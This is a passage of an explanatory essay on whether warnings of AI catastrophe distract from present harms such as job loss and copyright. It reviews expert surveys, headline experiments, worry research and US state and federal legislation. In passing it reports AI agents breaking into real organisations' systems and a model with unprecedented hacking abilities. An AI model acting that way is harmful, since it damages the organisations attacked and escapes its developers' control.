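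People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, and the result depends on how the researchers sort the answers. A direct question prompts people to think about extinction. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions from Grace's team and declined to answer because he thought many of them were written from a doomer's perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk, and that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

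It is also unclear what researchers mean by 5%. Some may write it to mean "very unlikely" and would accept one in ten thousand just as readily. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI lab, a 10% "p(doom)" (insiders' term for the probability that AI ends in disaster) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside hear it as they would hear an airline announce a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

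Both surveys are also getting old. The UCL paper came out in March 2026, but the researchers it surveyed answered in June and July 2024. Tech Brew (2025) noted that this was before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Grace's respondents answered even earlier. Neither survey shows what AI researchers think after a year in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems.

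### Who counts as an expert, and who answers?

The five main surveys drew on different kinds of expert, and most of the people they invited did not take part.

| Survey | Who counted as an expert | Share of those invited who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | People with experience or publications in AI risk | 20% of those invited directly or by colleagues |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers posted online, including some social scientists | 4% to 8%, depending on the method of counting |
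| Grace and colleagues | Authors of papers at six leading AI conferences and journals | 15% |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Authors of papers at three machine-learning conferences | 1.5% |
| Brauner and colleagues | Academics with more than a year's experience in AI | About 26% |

Of the 272 people on the Delphi panel, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years. People who think these risks are overblown rarely make a career of studying them, and some panellists had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues accept that these volunteers may be unusually worried. They add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than generalist forecasters with good track records do.

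Researchers who publish machine-learning papers know how to build AI systems, but many have never studied how those systems might escape control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea Carlsmith's argument relies on, and the experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Even so, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

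Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. Familiarity made less difference in Grace's survey. Researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or a similar outcome.

That result is also the best evidence that worried people did not inflate the 5% by answering more often, because someone who has barely considered the subject is unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear. Grace and colleagues also paid respondents, which gives less interested researchers a reason to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed their UCL survey to 99,516 people and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, only 4% of those invited, and AI Impacts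 uses the 4% figure when it criticises the survey.

Neither team is neutral. AI Impacts has long focused on existential risk, and Grace is defending her own work. The UCL team argues that policymakers should work on problems the public already worries about instead of speculating about future ones. These views may influence how each team presents its results, but they can't explain why one figure is 3% and the other is 5%, because the two figures measure different things.

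AI researchers may not be the right experts on job loss. A computer scientist who helped build a chatbot has no special knowledge of how many people a call centre will dismiss after buying it. The manager, the union and labour economists may all know more. Pew's experts also had a different picture of everyday life from the public. According to Wiblin's interview, nearly 80% of them thought that Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, while only 27% of adults said so, though some people use AI without noticing.

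Few of these experts work at the companies that build the most capable systems. Only nine members of the Delphi panel said they worked for a leading AI company, and 77% of the UCL respondents were at universities or research organisations. Employees of the leading companies see models months before anyone else, but their salaries, and often the value of their shares, depend on those models. Some, including Hubinger, have given far higher estimates of the danger than the median researcher. A survey with a high response rate inside those companies would show whether their colleagues agree.

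## Does hearing about catastrophe reduce worry about present harms?

Surveys can show how people rank job loss and catastrophe, but not whether hearing about one changes what they think of the other. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments in 2024. Their results are evidence against the distraction hypothesis, but the version they tested is narrower than the one most critics have in mind.

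### What five headlines did

The experiments involved 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced each sample for gender and political ideology.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups read five about harms AI is already causing or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that no topic would sound more sensational than another.

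Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, a measure they call "capability". In May they split this into separate ratings of likelihood and impact, and in June they used all three measures.

The separate questions about likelihood and significance matter because distraction could affect one answer and not the other. Someone who reads the extinction headlines may still think AI is just as likely to cost people their jobs, but find job loss less significant compared with the end of the world.

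The headlines raised readers' average rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. If the distraction hypothesis is right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning that they wrote them down before collecting the data. If the headlines had no effect on anything, 69 tests would still produce about three or four significant results by chance. Researchers correct for this by raising the p-values, most simply by multiplying each one by the number of tests.

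| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
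| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates rose, although only the first is clearly distinguishable from chance. The other estimate, the impact that people expected present harms to have, fell by 0.42, which is what would happen if many readers reacted like Femi.

The June experiment is a better reason to ignore that fall than the adjusted p-value of 0.051, which is practically the same evidence as 0.049 would have been. More people answered the same question in that experiment, and the result was a small rise. Judging by its unadjusted p-value, the June estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of 0.42 is hard to believe for the June participants, but a fall of up to about 0.2 is still possible.

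The June study did not exactly repeat the May one. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, whereas the June participants rated all of them. Either difference, or chance, could explain why the results diverged. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which describes these results better than their title's unqualified claim that the warnings "do not distract".

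### What the ratings leave out

In June, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but expected the impact of both to be about equally large. None of these three ratings measures worry, since someone who thinks a plane crash is very unlikely can still fear it more than catching a cold. Yet the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* presents the result as a finding about fear, with a picture caption saying that we fear for our jobs more than for our survival.

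Participants also didn't have to choose between concerns. A campaigner could keep rating job loss at eight out of ten while spending all her campaigning time on extinction. Critics such as Buolamwini were complaining mainly that present harms would lose money and legislators' attention, which these ratings don't measure.

The article gives one combined result for present harms, including bias, misinformation and job losses, so a rise in concern about misinformation could hide a fall in concern about jobs. The article doesn't name copyright as one of these harms or report a result for it. These experiments therefore can't show whether talk of extinction has drawn attention away from an illustrator's complaint about copyright.

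The control group read nothing, so the experiment measured the effect of adding extinction headlines, not of replacing other news with them. In a newspaper, a front-page story about extinction may replace one about layoffs, and readers might then care less about layoffs because they have heard less about them. That would be a kind of distraction, even if the extinction story didn't change anyone's opinion of job loss.

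The reading was also brief and followed a year of widely reported extinction warnings. If those warnings had already made people care less about present harms, they would have affected the control group too, and five more headlines might have made little difference.

Warnings can now cite AI agents that have attacked real organisations, which nobody could do in 2024. Warnings based on real incidents seem more persuasive, as they were in the Engagious focus groups. They could therefore distract people more from present harms, or make people more worried about everything AI does. We can't tell which from the 2024 experiments. Emma Hoes is suitably modest in her own summary in the University of Zurich article, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

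### An hour at Harvard

The audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 heard much more about catastrophic AI risk than five headlines could convey. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spent 13 minutes explaining why he thinks sufficiently advanced AI threatens to wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

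About 180 people came, and 89 completed a survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. The rise looks large partly because they had to choose between bands such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up one band. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

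Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as people who attended a talk on another subject. Some of the audience may have changed their answers because the arguments convinced them, and others because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who clearly wanted them to. Soares was also reporting on the effect of his own talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that the audience chose to come and may have felt social pressure, though the survey was anonymous.

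The bigger problem with using this survey to test the distraction hypothesis is that it had no questions about jobs or any other near-term harm. It included a question on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. But respondents didn't have to say what should become less of a priority as a result. Questions on job loss and copyright would have shown at least whether concern about them fell during the evening.

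The alarming articles that Hou and colleagues gave people hardly changed their views on whether AI would replace workers. This is consistent with doubts about the distraction hypothesis, but a study with only 97 readers could easily have missed a small fall in the belief that AI would replace workers.

### Is there only so much worry to go round?

The distraction hypothesis resembles an older idea in psychology. In the 1990s, Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when one fear grows, others shrink. She developed the idea to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls.

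Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, apply it to AI. They compare superintelligence to the Siberian tiger, which gets far more public sympathy than an endangered mole-rat. Superintelligence has Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, while climate change has nothing so gripping. They fear that people will therefore worry too much about superintelligence and too little about the climate. They separate worry that grows because of new evidence, such as what ChatGPT turned out to be able to do, from worry that grows because of a good film, and they don't say that all worry about superintelligence is mistaken.

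Agar and Vilaça's argument is about climate change, but if worry is finite it should apply to jobs as well. They offer no measurements, though, and the passage they quote from Weber is about attention, which she calls "small and very finite". People can stay worried about something they aren't paying attention to. A woman whose father is in hospital may not think about her mortgage all week, but she would probably say she was still worried about it if you asked her.

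The pandemic was an unusually good test of whether a huge new worry would push out an old one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, how serious it was for them and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19.

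Attention to the climate, however, appears to have fallen. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Tweets mentioning Covid made up only about 1.5% of the total, so they added far too few tweets to explain the drop. Unless people were tweeting more than twice as much overall, they were tweeting about the climate less.

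In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found the same split. As attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it didn't. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Weber co-wrote the paper, so its conclusion is harder to dismiss as the work of a rival.

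Other evidence is less clear. Earlier research, some of it Weber's, had found that people became more doubtful about climate change after the 2008 recession. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, cites studies in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic or armed conflicts, and calls the evidence mixed. The British survey had no comparison group, because everybody lived through the pandemic. Climate protests and Australian wildfires might have raised concern and so hidden a drop caused by Covid. But Evensen and colleagues found that views changed no differently among people who had heard about those events than among people who hadn't.

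They suggest instead that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. That would make it a poor guide to AI. Most people have had decades to form an opinion about the climate but only a few years to form one about chatbots taking their jobs, so the newer worry may be easier to displace. But the pandemic closed schools, emptied offices and killed people's relatives. If all that barely reduced concern about the climate, a few headlines about superintelligence seem unlikely to displace worry about jobs. Critics have a stronger case when they say that the warnings take up attention, though whether that has prevented any laws or grants depends on what governments and funders did.

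Worry may also spread from one danger to another. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls this the "affect-generalization" hypothesis, the main rival to the finite pool. It seems especially plausible when two dangers have the same source. Someone who learns that developers can't reliably control their most advanced systems has reason to be warier of the chatbot her employer just bought. The clear rise in the February experiment fits this explanation, though the weaker June results give it little support.

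Engagious built its messages on the assumption that concern about present harms can spread to catastrophe. Its script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children to win the audience's trust, then moved on to catastrophe. But the consultancy had no control group, so its results can't show whether the session made people more or less worried about jobs.

### A better experiment

A better test would last for weeks and make people choose. Researchers could recruit several thousand adults who represent the whole population, with extra call-centre workers and illustrators, and send each of them a short daily news digest for a month. They would assign people at random to one of four versions:

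- stories about layoffs and copyright lawsuits
- the same stories, plus warnings of catastrophe
- warnings of catastrophe in place of half of those stories
- news that has nothing to do with AI

If adding warnings about catastrophe lowered concern about layoffs, the distraction hypothesis would be right. If concern fell only when the warnings replaced stories about layoffs, the cause would be the missing coverage, and editors could prevent the drop by running both.

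The researchers would ask people at the end of the month, and again some weeks later, how worried they were about job loss, copyright and loss of control, with a separate question for each. Then they would give everyone $10 to divide between real charities. Coleman and colleagues had people divide limited resources between preventing extinction and addressing other social problems, and the same method would work here with real money.

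The list of charities would need at least one unrelated to AI. Otherwise, every extra dollar for research on controlling AI would have to come from jobs or copyright, and the experiment would show distraction whatever people felt. Suppose people who haven't seen the warnings give an average of $3 to retraining workers, $1 to artists' legal costs, $1 to research on controlling AI and $5 to a food bank. If those who have seen the warnings give $3, $1, $3 and $3, the extra $2 for research has come from the food bank, and the workers and artists have lost nothing. If they give $2, $0, $3 and $5, the extra $2 has come from the workers and artists.

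The money couldn't replace the questions about worry, because one can change without the other. In Menon and Zhang's experiment on forecasts of job loss, summarised by UC Merced, the forecasts taken together made people more concerned about unemployment but no more willing to support policies against it.

The researchers should also say in advance how large a fall in worry about present harms would count as distraction. Otherwise, critics can treat any fall as proof, and their opponents can treat any statistically insignificant result as a refutation, even if the study was too small to detect the effect.

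Even a clear fall in donations for retraining wouldn't show that anyone had been misled. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* distinguishes running out of worry from deliberately comparing two risks and deciding that one can wait. People who moved their money after reading good evidence of a greater danger would be responding reasonably, so whether the workers had a fair complaint would depend on whether the warnings were accurate.

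## Has attention to catastrophe held back action on jobs and copyright?

Even if warnings of extinction changed nobody's opinions, they could still stop legislators from passing a law that would help workers, or lead a funder to withhold a campaign group's grant. Evidence of this has to come from what funders, journalists and legislators have done.

### Four ways the warnings might distract

Critics rarely spell out how the distraction happens. Swoboda and colleagues therefore pieced an argument together from press articles, a *Nature* editorial and a 2024 blog post by Thorstad. It starts from four supposed effects of talk about existential risk:

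- Hype grows, and investors put more money into AI.
- Technology executives dominate debates about policy and argue for regulating themselves.
- Companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- Politicians write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

The other premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly all of the premises. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, whose campaign for a pause would suffer if the argument were right. That is a reason to check their examples, most of which come from 2024 or earlier.

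They agree that investment soared. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But they see no evidence that the warnings caused this, and they consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation. They add that richer companies could also spend more on addressing present harms. A critic can fairly answer that the warnings may have added to a boom that ChatGPT began, and that extra investment might hurt workers by bringing automation sooner. But the investment would then cause that harm whether or not anyone was distracted.

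Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside executives. They think executives are prominent because they are rich and powerful, as tobacco and energy executives were when they dominated debates by playing risks down. But signing a statement is much easier than getting a meeting with a president. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump that September. The critics predicted something close to this, with executives negotiating promises about their own conduct. It is unclear whether unions or authors would have had more influence if nobody had mentioned extinction.

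Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which it would have little reason to do if talk of danger helped it. The OpenAI example is the stronger one. Google's quick response is weak evidence of how companies treat job loss or copyright, because inaccurate pictures embarrass a company in front of its customers, whereas some customers pay for chatbots that replace call-centre staff, and copied books improve the product.

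Swoboda and colleagues had strong evidence at the time that concern about catastrophe was not distracting politicians from other harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job displacement. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and California enacted a law on catastrophic risk later that year.

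They also dispute the step from these effects to distraction, because concern about a large danger can draw attention to smaller ones. They concede that the warnings could cause "some" distraction. For example, a developer worried about bias might remove toxic text from the training data, which a developer worried about extinction might consider a waste of effort. That concession makes the conclusion true as they worded it, because their wording doesn't specify how much distraction. Their objection is therefore that nobody has shown the distraction to be large. They fairly call the argument "largely unsupported", but it could still be true.

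### An early test of searches and grants

Swoboda and colleagues rely on a late-2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people worried about catastrophe. He looked at government policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. He reasoned that if the warnings of spring 2023 had drawn attention away from present harms, some of these should show it.

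Warnings about AI catastrophe mostly didn't draw attention or funding away from other concerns about AI. After the warnings, searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more common than in the months before, and well-known critics of AI companies gained followers at least as quickly. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's research institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year.

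The clearest result in the other direction was for copyright. Grunewald estimated that when searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by about 0.3, after allowing for general interest in AI. He considers this fairly uninformative, because people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI, and searches for it rose overall after the warnings. He didn't track job loss, so his study is a better test of whether attention to extinction risk distracts from bias than of whether it distracts from jobs or copyright.

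Rising numbers also can't show what would have happened without the warnings about extinction. For example, if the Ford Foundation would have given Buolamwini's group $2 million without them, the warnings cost the group $670,000 even though its grant went up. It is equally possible that the warnings alarmed the foundation into giving more than it had planned. ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything to do with AI, so attention to present harms could have grown even while the warnings were holding it back. Grunewald tries to remove that common cause with a statistical model, but the model works only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, which he doubts.

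### One article in fourteen

Journalists wrote about existential risk less often than many critics supposed. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines 16,312 English-language articles about harm from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of them. Economic risk, which includes job loss and financial instability, appeared in about 25%. Legal risk and threats to people's rights appeared in 33%, but that category is mostly about privacy and discrimination, and copyright is a smaller part of it.

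An article could count in more than one group, so a larger share for one doesn't necessarily mean a smaller share for another. A front-page story also counts the same as a paragraph on page 20. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles on their list, mainly because of paywalls and missing pages, and the language model that sorted them put about 15% of a test sample in a plainly wrong category. The choice of outlets also matters, because business journalists have an obvious reason to write about jobs. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a similar study of 12,385 articles, three business publications (*Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider*) supplied about a quarter of the American articles.

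Even allowing for a large margin of error, journalists covered economic harm much more than extinction in the period when the distraction argument became popular. But the sample ends two years before the resignations of September 2026, and nobody knows how many more articles about layoffs the same journalists would have written if they had ignored extinction.

### What American legislators wrote about

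*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts how often 684 federal documents on AI deal with each of the 24 risks from the Delphi study. The documents include bills, laws, executive orders and agency guidance, and the latest are from January 2026.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
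| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse employment | 36 | 7 |
| Devaluation of human work and creativity | 16 | 0 |

Misaligned goals and employment were each covered in between 5% and 6% of documents, far fewer than ordinary computer security. Even if misalignment drew some attention away from jobs, it received little or no more attention than they did.

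Critics could reasonably add the row on dangerous capabilities, since many catastrophic scenarios depend on them. That would give catastrophe up to 50 documents with detailed measures, compared with seven for employment. But the comparison understates protections for workers, because Hung and colleagues used an archive that leaves out most general laws. Unemployment insurance and ordinary copyright law therefore don't count, although both protect people from some of the harm AI might do. The count also mixes failed bills with laws in force.

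### Laws in force

American states have passed most of the country's AI laws. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* reports that state legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Richards and colleagues had argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year. Some limit must exist, but state legislatures were evidently nowhere near it on AI in 2023.

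States had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, according to Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Companion chatbots were the most common topic, with 14 laws, many of them meant to protect children. Few states had legislated on catastrophic risk. In 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to explain how they assess critical risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois became the third state to do so in 2026. Its law also requires outside audits starting in 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*.

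These laws set a low threshold for catastrophe. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* puts it at more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. The Delphi study's financial threshold was a hundred times higher. So a legislator could vote for such a law without believing AI might end civilisation.

Three states also have rules about layoffs caused by AI (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). American employers already have to give formal notice of mass layoffs, and in 2025 New York began asking them whether AI was a reason. Connecticut's requirement took effect in October 2026. California's requirement, which Governor Newsom signed in September along with three other bills on AI at work, takes effect in July 2027.

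State laws show no sign of a large trade-off between action on catastrophe and action on jobs. If laws on catastrophe were crowding out laws on jobs, states with one kind would tend to lack the other, but California and New York have both. Connecticut, which has a layoff rule, also passed one provision of the frontier laws in 2026, protection for whistleblowers at AI developers. Six laws are too few to prove anything, and a legislature inclined to regulate technology will probably regulate several parts of it, which would produce this overlap even if each law made the next one slightly harder to pass.

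Both kinds of law are also modest. A frontier law requires a developer to publish its safety plans, a layoff law requires an employer to disclose that AI played a part, and neither compensates dismissed workers. In the first year of New York's layoff rule, no employer cited AI in a notice. Over roughly the same period, from January to November 2026, the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide that employers attributed to AI. Either AI hardly affected layoffs in New York or, more plausibly, employers speak more freely to investors than to the state's labour department.

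The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers both catastrophe and copyright. Adopted in 2024, it requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Legislators added both sets of duties to the European Commission's 2021 proposal during the same negotiations, which suggests that they didn't have to choose between them. The act does less about employment. It regulates software that employers use to hire and manage workers, but doesn't prevent employers from automating jobs.

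### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed none of the main proposals on either subject by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals on frontier AI, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

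Legislators had been introducing bills on jobs for longer. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* found six between March 2025 and March 2026, mainly about collecting data and training workers. More ambitious bills followed later in 2026. Senator Mark Kelly proposed making the AI industry pay for retraining and a stronger safety net, and his office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers in support. Senator Ron Wyden's bill would extend unemployment benefits from the current standard of up to 26 weeks to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes it as part of a series of recent bills.

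So proposals on jobs became bolder in the same months that alarm about catastrophe grew. Sometimes the same people were behind both. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic representative from California, is one of three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act and also co-leads a bill to make employers report AI layoffs. In August she joined a third bill, on mass unemployment (Office of Representative Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Her time is limited, but worrying about catastrophe plainly hasn't stopped her from working on job loss.

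We can't yet conclude much from the lack of results. Hung and colleagues found that several federal measures took more than a year to go from proposal to law, and one took 664 days. If a bill proposed in October 2026 hasn't passed by December, it may just need more time.

The US administration has done more about frontier models than about jobs. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June the administration asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, used export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, and asked OpenAI to restrict a third. This is the best evidence for the critics' claim that leaders attend to dramatic dangers first. But officials acted mainly because they worried that people would use the models for hacking, which was already a danger, and not because they feared misaligned superintelligence.

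### A trade that workers might have lost

Crowding out is easiest to see when two causes compete for something that can't grow, such as a meeting's agenda. For example, Grunewald counted four roundtables about risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and three were on subjects related to existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally deals with global dangers, as climate summits deal with warming more than with local air pollution. That reply works for some harms, but it is weak for copyright, which also raises international problems. A developer can copy a British novel on a computer in California, which makes it hard to sue in London, as Getty found, and a summit would have been a sensible place to discuss that. Even so, losing one roundtable matters little unless it led to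 the loss of a treaty or law, and nobody has shown that it did.

The Great American AI Act might have harmed workers much more. U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June 2026. It would have set the country's first federal safety rules for frontier models. In exchange, for three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" how companies develop AI.

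Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state laws. Trahan said she changed her mind because Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Obernolte therefore got the vote he needed because of a fear of dangerous AI. This is better evidence of crowding out than any trend in searches or grants, because Trahan herself explained why she accepted the exchange.

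How much workers stood to lose is disputed. Laws requiring layoff notices regulate employers, so the draft would probably not have affected them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) was worried about software that suppresses wages or decides whom to dismiss, because a state can't fix such software without interfering in how developers train it. Many authors want state laws that make developers disclose their training data, and those would have been at risk for the same reason. Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) argued that the threat of a lawsuit from companies might be enough to make a state with a small legal budget give up. Bullock reads the wording more narrowly, but still expects judges would apply it to more than laws on frontier AI.

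The draft did include some provisions for workers. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, it would affect how employers manage layoffs and how closely the government tracks AI's effect on jobs. But in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the heads of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions responded to the draft with a "Hard no".

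Many people who worry about catastrophe opposed the draft too. Bullock, who researches severe risks from AI, considers the draft's safety rules the best yet proposed, but he concluded that overriding so many state laws would make the draft harmful overall. By December the exchange was no longer under consideration. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three frontier bills, including Trahan's own, would override stronger state laws.

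Concern about catastrophe has also brought workers allies. In spring 2026 more than 40 organisations signed a letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of AI law. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists the trade-union federation AFL-CIO, the Writers Guild of America West, the National Association of Voice Actors and the Future of Life Institute, which signed after the others had sent the letter. The institute would have had no reason to add its name late if it saw concern about jobs as competing with its own cause. Signing takes little effort, though, so it doesn't prove that the institute would spend its own money on workers.

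### Is lobbying a better explanation?

Federal bills on AI catastrophe and on jobs have both stalled, as we would expect if the main obstacle was opposition to regulating AI at all. If distraction were the main reason workers had no federal protection from AI, Congress should have passed laws on catastrophe while neglecting jobs. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, including one that would have imposed audits on advanced developers. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

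Industry money is part of that opposition. The letter to Congress says that the AI industry, its investors and lobbyists spent hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 trying to stop states from passing AI laws. The signatories oppose the industry, so the figure needs checking against lobbying records. AFL-CIO (2025) also accused the industry's lobbyists of weakening or blocking safety measures. But the lobbying doesn't always succeed. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*).

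Federal pressure may also have influenced what the states did. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome, but exempted some subjects, including child safety and data centres. Between January and July 2026, 29 states passed AI laws, compared with 39 by the same point in 2025, and many of the new laws dealt with the exempted subjects. Babwah Brennen thinks the order may have helped cause this, although child safety and data centres were popular subjects anyway. If it did, child safety may have taken legislative time from both catastrophe and jobs.

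Critics could still argue that companies accept rules about catastrophe to avoid rules about workers that would cost them more. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois frontier law after opposing similar ones elsewhere, which is consistent with that argument but also with OpenAI wanting one standard across the country. To determine which explanation is right, we would need to compare what each company spent fighting frontier bills with what it spent fighting bills about layoffs and training data.

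Concern about catastrophe doesn't seem to have distracted the American or British government from copyright. The American government has sided against the authors in the OpenAI case. British ministers had many chances to consider copyright before they dropped their opt-out plan, and they still haven't settled on a policy.

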